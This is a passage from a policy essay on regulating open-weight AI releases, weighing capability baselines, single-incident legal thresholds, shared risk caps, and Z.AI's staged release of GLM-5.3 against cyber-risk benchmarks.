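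A fixed baseline also becomes less informative as models improve. Once every leading model is far above the novice threshold, crossing it no longer distinguishes a model slightly more dangerous than its predecessor from one ten times as dangerous. The rule then needs higher thresholds, which developers have to define before their models reach them.

The main objection to a fixed baseline is that it may block a release that would change nothing because an equally capable model is already public. The best answer is to use both a fixed and a moving baseline, each for a different decision. The fixed baseline shows whether total risk has become too high, which is a reason to strengthen defences or restrict a whole class of models. The moving baseline shows whether withholding a particular model would help. Developers should publish both results.

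A regulator could exempt a model that is no more capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. The exemption should not cover slightly more capable models, because risk builds up through a series of small improvements.

The July 2025 version of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, lets a developer skip independent outside evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error, and must not create materially different dangers. The developer must also know the reference model well, which makes it hard to use a rival's closed model as the reference.

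This rule is stricter than asking whether a release adds much risk, because it doesn't allow a series of noticeable increases. Small errors could still add up if each exempted model became the reference for the next. A regulator could prevent this by always comparing new models with the original reference, but that comparison still wouldn't count harm that grows with the number of users, since a model that is no more dangerous than its predecessor can reach many more people.

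### Single incidents in the law

Under California's SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. According to Anterola and colleagues, New York's RAISE Act uses the same figures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also refers to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses "arising from a single incident".

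This definition does address tail risk, because it covers foreseeable risks and so requires a developer to consider a catastrophe before one happens. But the phrase in OpenAI's version, "foreseeable and material", doesn't specify how likely the incident must be, so two developers could reasonably choose very different probability thresholds.

The definition would miss nearly all the aggregate harm in Anterola and colleagues' cybercrime estimate. Only two of the estimate's ten kinds of attack cost more than $1 billion per success on average. These are disruption of critical infrastructure and attacks on a whole country, and together they account for about $10 million of the $67.9 billion that AI adds.

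Deaths can fall below the threshold in the same way. A chatbot that contributed to 100 separate deaths a year would never reach it, because no incident would kill more than one person.

Defenders of the law can reply that other laws deal with small harms, as the state lawsuits against OpenAI show. This argument is stronger for closed services than for open models. A ChatGPT customer has a relationship with OpenAI, but someone defrauded by a criminal using a downloaded model may never learn which model it was.

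OpenAI's framework covers one diffuse harm, the manipulation of public opinion. The company thinks monitoring after deployment suits this risk better than testing before release. Developers can't monitor private copies of open-weight models, so those copies lack the safeguard OpenAI prefers.

### An annual limit on expected harm

A legislature could close the gap by adding an annual total to the definition. Anterola and colleagues use $1 billion a year as a reference point, but warn that it isn't equivalent to the figure in SB 53, which applies to a single incident. An annual limit of $500 million would require safeguards that cut exposure to about 0.74% of its level under ordinary public access, half of what a $1 billion limit would allow.

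A regulator could not enforce such a limit by watching crime figures, because one billion dollars is 0.2% of the central estimate of annual cybercrime costs, far less than the uncertainty in that estimate. The regulator would have to rely on a calculation, and a developer could dispute every input. The calculation also leaves out most of what defenders gain from the same model, so a strict limit could block a release that reduced crime overall.

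Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a capability test as a trigger for stronger safeguards. A model reaches the lowest level when it completes The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, at a rate distinguishable from zero. Higher levels cover finding unknown flaws independently and breaking into well-defended targets. The test doesn't depend on the dollar figures, and it isn't meant to settle whether a developer should release the model. Each company could still adopt stricter rules.

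A common trigger would have made a difference in April 2026. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards. Claude Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the simulated attack, but its result triggered no requirements under Anthropic's policy, which had no threshold for hacking.

Companies could exploit the details of the test. Models do up to 59% better when their computing budget rises from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), so a company could stay below the trigger by testing its model with a smaller budget. The proposal fixes the budget at 100 million tokens and requires testers to choose the number of attempts in advance.

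That number needs to be large. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts in a short test, but only about a 5% chance of failing all 60 in a longer one. Anterola and colleagues also want to avoid a decision that depends on one lucky run, so they require the lower end of a standard (Clopper–Pearson) confidence interval to be above zero. But a single success in ten attempts is enough to meet this requirement, because it gives a lower end of about 0.25%. A regulator who wanted protection against flukes would have to require a higher minimum.

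Tests also become outdated quickly. For the level that covers finding and exploiting flaws, Anterola and colleagues suggested CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks built from real software flaws. They cited a top score of about 20%. Less than a month later, Z.AI reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%. A trigger still works after models pass it, but it doesn't measure how far past it they are.

Independent testers could check these capabilities now, but no organisation has the power to demand the data needed to judge companies' safeguards against a common standard. Anterola and colleagues note that SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, which gives a company a reason to promise less. They see the EU's code or a successor to SB 53 as possible routes to enforcement.

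### Sharing one cap among developers

A government could instead cap the combined risk from all models. In the earlier series, where each release adds 0.1 percentage points, a cap of 1.1% would allow ten releases. This addresses the objection about accumulation, because the cap would block the eleventh release however little risk it added.

The cap wouldn't have to stop progress permanently. If defenders removed 5% of the existing risk each year, risk would fall by about 0.055 points in the first year at the cap, and after two years there would be room for another release of the same size. Developers would have a reason to pay for better defences, since these would make room for their own models.

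The developer of a closed model could give back its share of the allowance by withdrawing the model or improving its safeguards, but an open-weight developer couldn't. An open-weight release would take up part of the allowance until defences or newer technology made the model harmless. A fair system would count the release for that whole period, so open release would use more of the allowance but would not be banned.

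A shared cap could favour early developers. If the first ten took all the allowances, a newcomer with a safer or more useful model would have to wait. A government could avoid this by making allowances expire, auctioning them regularly or reserving some for new companies. Auctions would favour rich companies, so a reserve would probably still be necessary.

Counting only marginal risk against each developer's allowance would create the opposite unfairness. Suppose the first model with a new ability adds 0.3 points of risk, and two later models with the same ability add nothing. The first developer would be responsible for all 0.3 points. The three developers could instead take on 0.1 points each, with the first regaining part of its allowance as the others release their models. Each would then be responsible for part of the risk, even if withdrawing its model alone would change little.

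An independent public institute would have to measure the total, and one or more governments acting together would have to set the cap. Companies could evade the cap by understating what their models can do or by leaving dangerous modifications to someone else. For the second problem, Tse and colleagues point to the EU's approach, under which a company takes on the duties of a provider if it significantly changes a model's capabilities or risks.

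The bigger obstacle is that estimates of the chance of a deliberate epidemic are too uncertain to show whether total risk has reached a cap. At least for biology, governments would have to use model capabilities as a substitute for probabilities.

OpenAI has proposed something similar, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary by the website ai-today.org. It would set common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. The proposal leaves the exact threshold open. These checks would reduce the pressure to match a careless rival, but they wouldn't cap cumulative risk, because any number of developers could pass them.

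### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Staged release requires less of governments, since a developer can do it alone. On 14 August 2026, Z.AI introduced GLM-5.3 but held back its weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company planned two weeks of testing and stronger safety controls, with access for selected security partners. Z.AI published the weights on 28 August, according to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

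Accounts of the stages differ. Tse and colleagues say that vetted partners tested the model before access widened. But ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026) reported on 15 August that subscribers to Z.AI's coding plan could already use it. Either the partners began testing before the announcement, or they had exclusive access for at most a day.

Z.AI had good reason to be careful. In its model card for *GLM-5.3*, the company acknowledges that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". The model was slightly better than two leading closed models at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them.

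| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench (exploiting flaws) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym (tasks solved in two hours, out of 869) | 29 | 105 | 181 | 216 |

Z.AI said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. The two-week delay left very little time for developers to fix so many and for users to install the fixes. It could help with the most urgent flaws, but most of the slower work had to continue after attackers could download the model.

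Z.AI chose the partners, set the length of the delay and decided when to publish. A developer under commercial pressure could technically comply with such a rule through a brief test by friendly partners. A stronger rule would keep each stage in place until, for instance, software makers had fixed the critical flaws or an outside institute had approved the next step. OpenAI and Anthropic impose a more lasting restriction by requiring organisations to register to use their models with the strongest hacking skills, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

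Z.AI had little control left after it published GLM-5.3's weights. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), the licence requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service. That might influence the largest cloud companies, but it exempts smaller hosts, and criminals will ignore it. The hardware requirement, which Cornelißen puts at a minimum of 217 GB, is a more effective barrier for casual users but won't stop a well-funded group.

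### Three zones and a periodic review

Tse and colleagues include staged release in a wider framework of three risk zones. A model is in the green zone if its remaining risk is broadly acceptable, including the risk from versions modified to cause harm. Its developer can publish the weights with ordinary documentation and monitoring. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further precautions, such as staged release or access for approved users. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release.

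The developer places a model by considering where people will use it, who might misuse it, what a well-resourced group could make it do, and how well society could withstand the harm. The judgement can therefore change for a good reason, because the same model becomes less dangerous to publish if hospitals and banks improve their defences.

Comparison with closed models is harder to justify in testing, where a model of a given ability gets lighter checks as closed models improve. The rule that suspends red-zone releases offers limited protection, because a light check may miss that a model belongs in the red zone.

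It can also be hard to say where a model stands relative to the best closed ones. GLM-5.3 was 0.7 points ahead of Fable 5 on CyberGym but almost 24 points behind on ExploitBench. A developer who wanted lighter testing could emphasise the second result. Requiring full tests above a fixed level of ability, regardless of what closed models can do, would remove that option. Models far below that level could still have lighter testing, which matters for small developers who can't afford long evaluations.

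The framework's direct measure against accumulation is a periodic review of capability trends, but it doesn't specify how often developers should do this or how much change should count. Each developer would also review the trend alone, although the total risk depends on everyone's models. A public institute that published a common review every six months would give developers the same starting point and make it harder for them to ignore an unwelcome result.

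Reviews should cover old models as well as new ones, because a published model can become more dangerous. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.AI attributes every improvement to further training. That training more than tripled the number of ExploitGym tasks the model solved in two hours. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so another well-resourced team might have been able to produce similar gains. A release assessment based only on what GLM-5.2 could do at the time would have underestimated what Z.AI was making available.

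A review can't recall a published model, so if developers find that one belongs in the red zone, the response must, according to Tse and colleagues, move to the wider ecosystem, including hosting sites and the companies that run models for others. A review can still correct the assumptions behind the next decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a useful practice for this. When the company accepts a risk, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons might no longer hold. An open-weight developer should ask before publication whether those conditions are likely to arise, since it will have few options if they do.

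Good reviews need data that open-weight developers mostly lack. Hugging Face counted 410,074 downloads of GLM-5.3 in one month, but that doesn't show how people use the model. Tse and colleagues suggest using indirect evidence, such as patterns of abuse on comparable closed services. Such evidence may reveal a rise in common crimes, but for a rare catastrophe there would usually be nothing to review until it was too late to prevent it.

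### Developers in other countries

National rules can't force a foreign developer to withhold a model, and people in the country can download its weights within hours. Strict rules in one country could therefore hold back its own companies without reducing the danger much. Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025 that one company could, after minimal evaluation, freely publish a model that another considered too dangerous. International agreement was also limited. The United States and the United Kingdom were not among the 64 signatories of the declaration from that year's AI summit in Paris.

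Licences don't solve the problem. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models even though the licence prohibited it. A government has more influence over companies that operate on its territory, so it could require hosting sites and cloud providers to check dangerous models wherever they came from. This would make such models harder to find and run, though determined users could get copies elsewhere.

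An agreement among so many countries may be easier to reach than expected, because only a few companies can build open-weight models close to the best closed ones. Z.AI voluntarily delayed GLM-5.3 and helped write a framework that calls for suspending the most dangerous releases. Companies can abandon this kind of restraint when a competitor moves faster, but governments can use these practices as a starting point.

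Governments can also pay for defences without anyone else's agreement. Faster software updates and screening of orders for synthetic DNA protect people against domestic models, foreign models and stolen weights. They also make every other rule in the table easier to satisfy, because a society that can withstand more harm can safely allow more releases.
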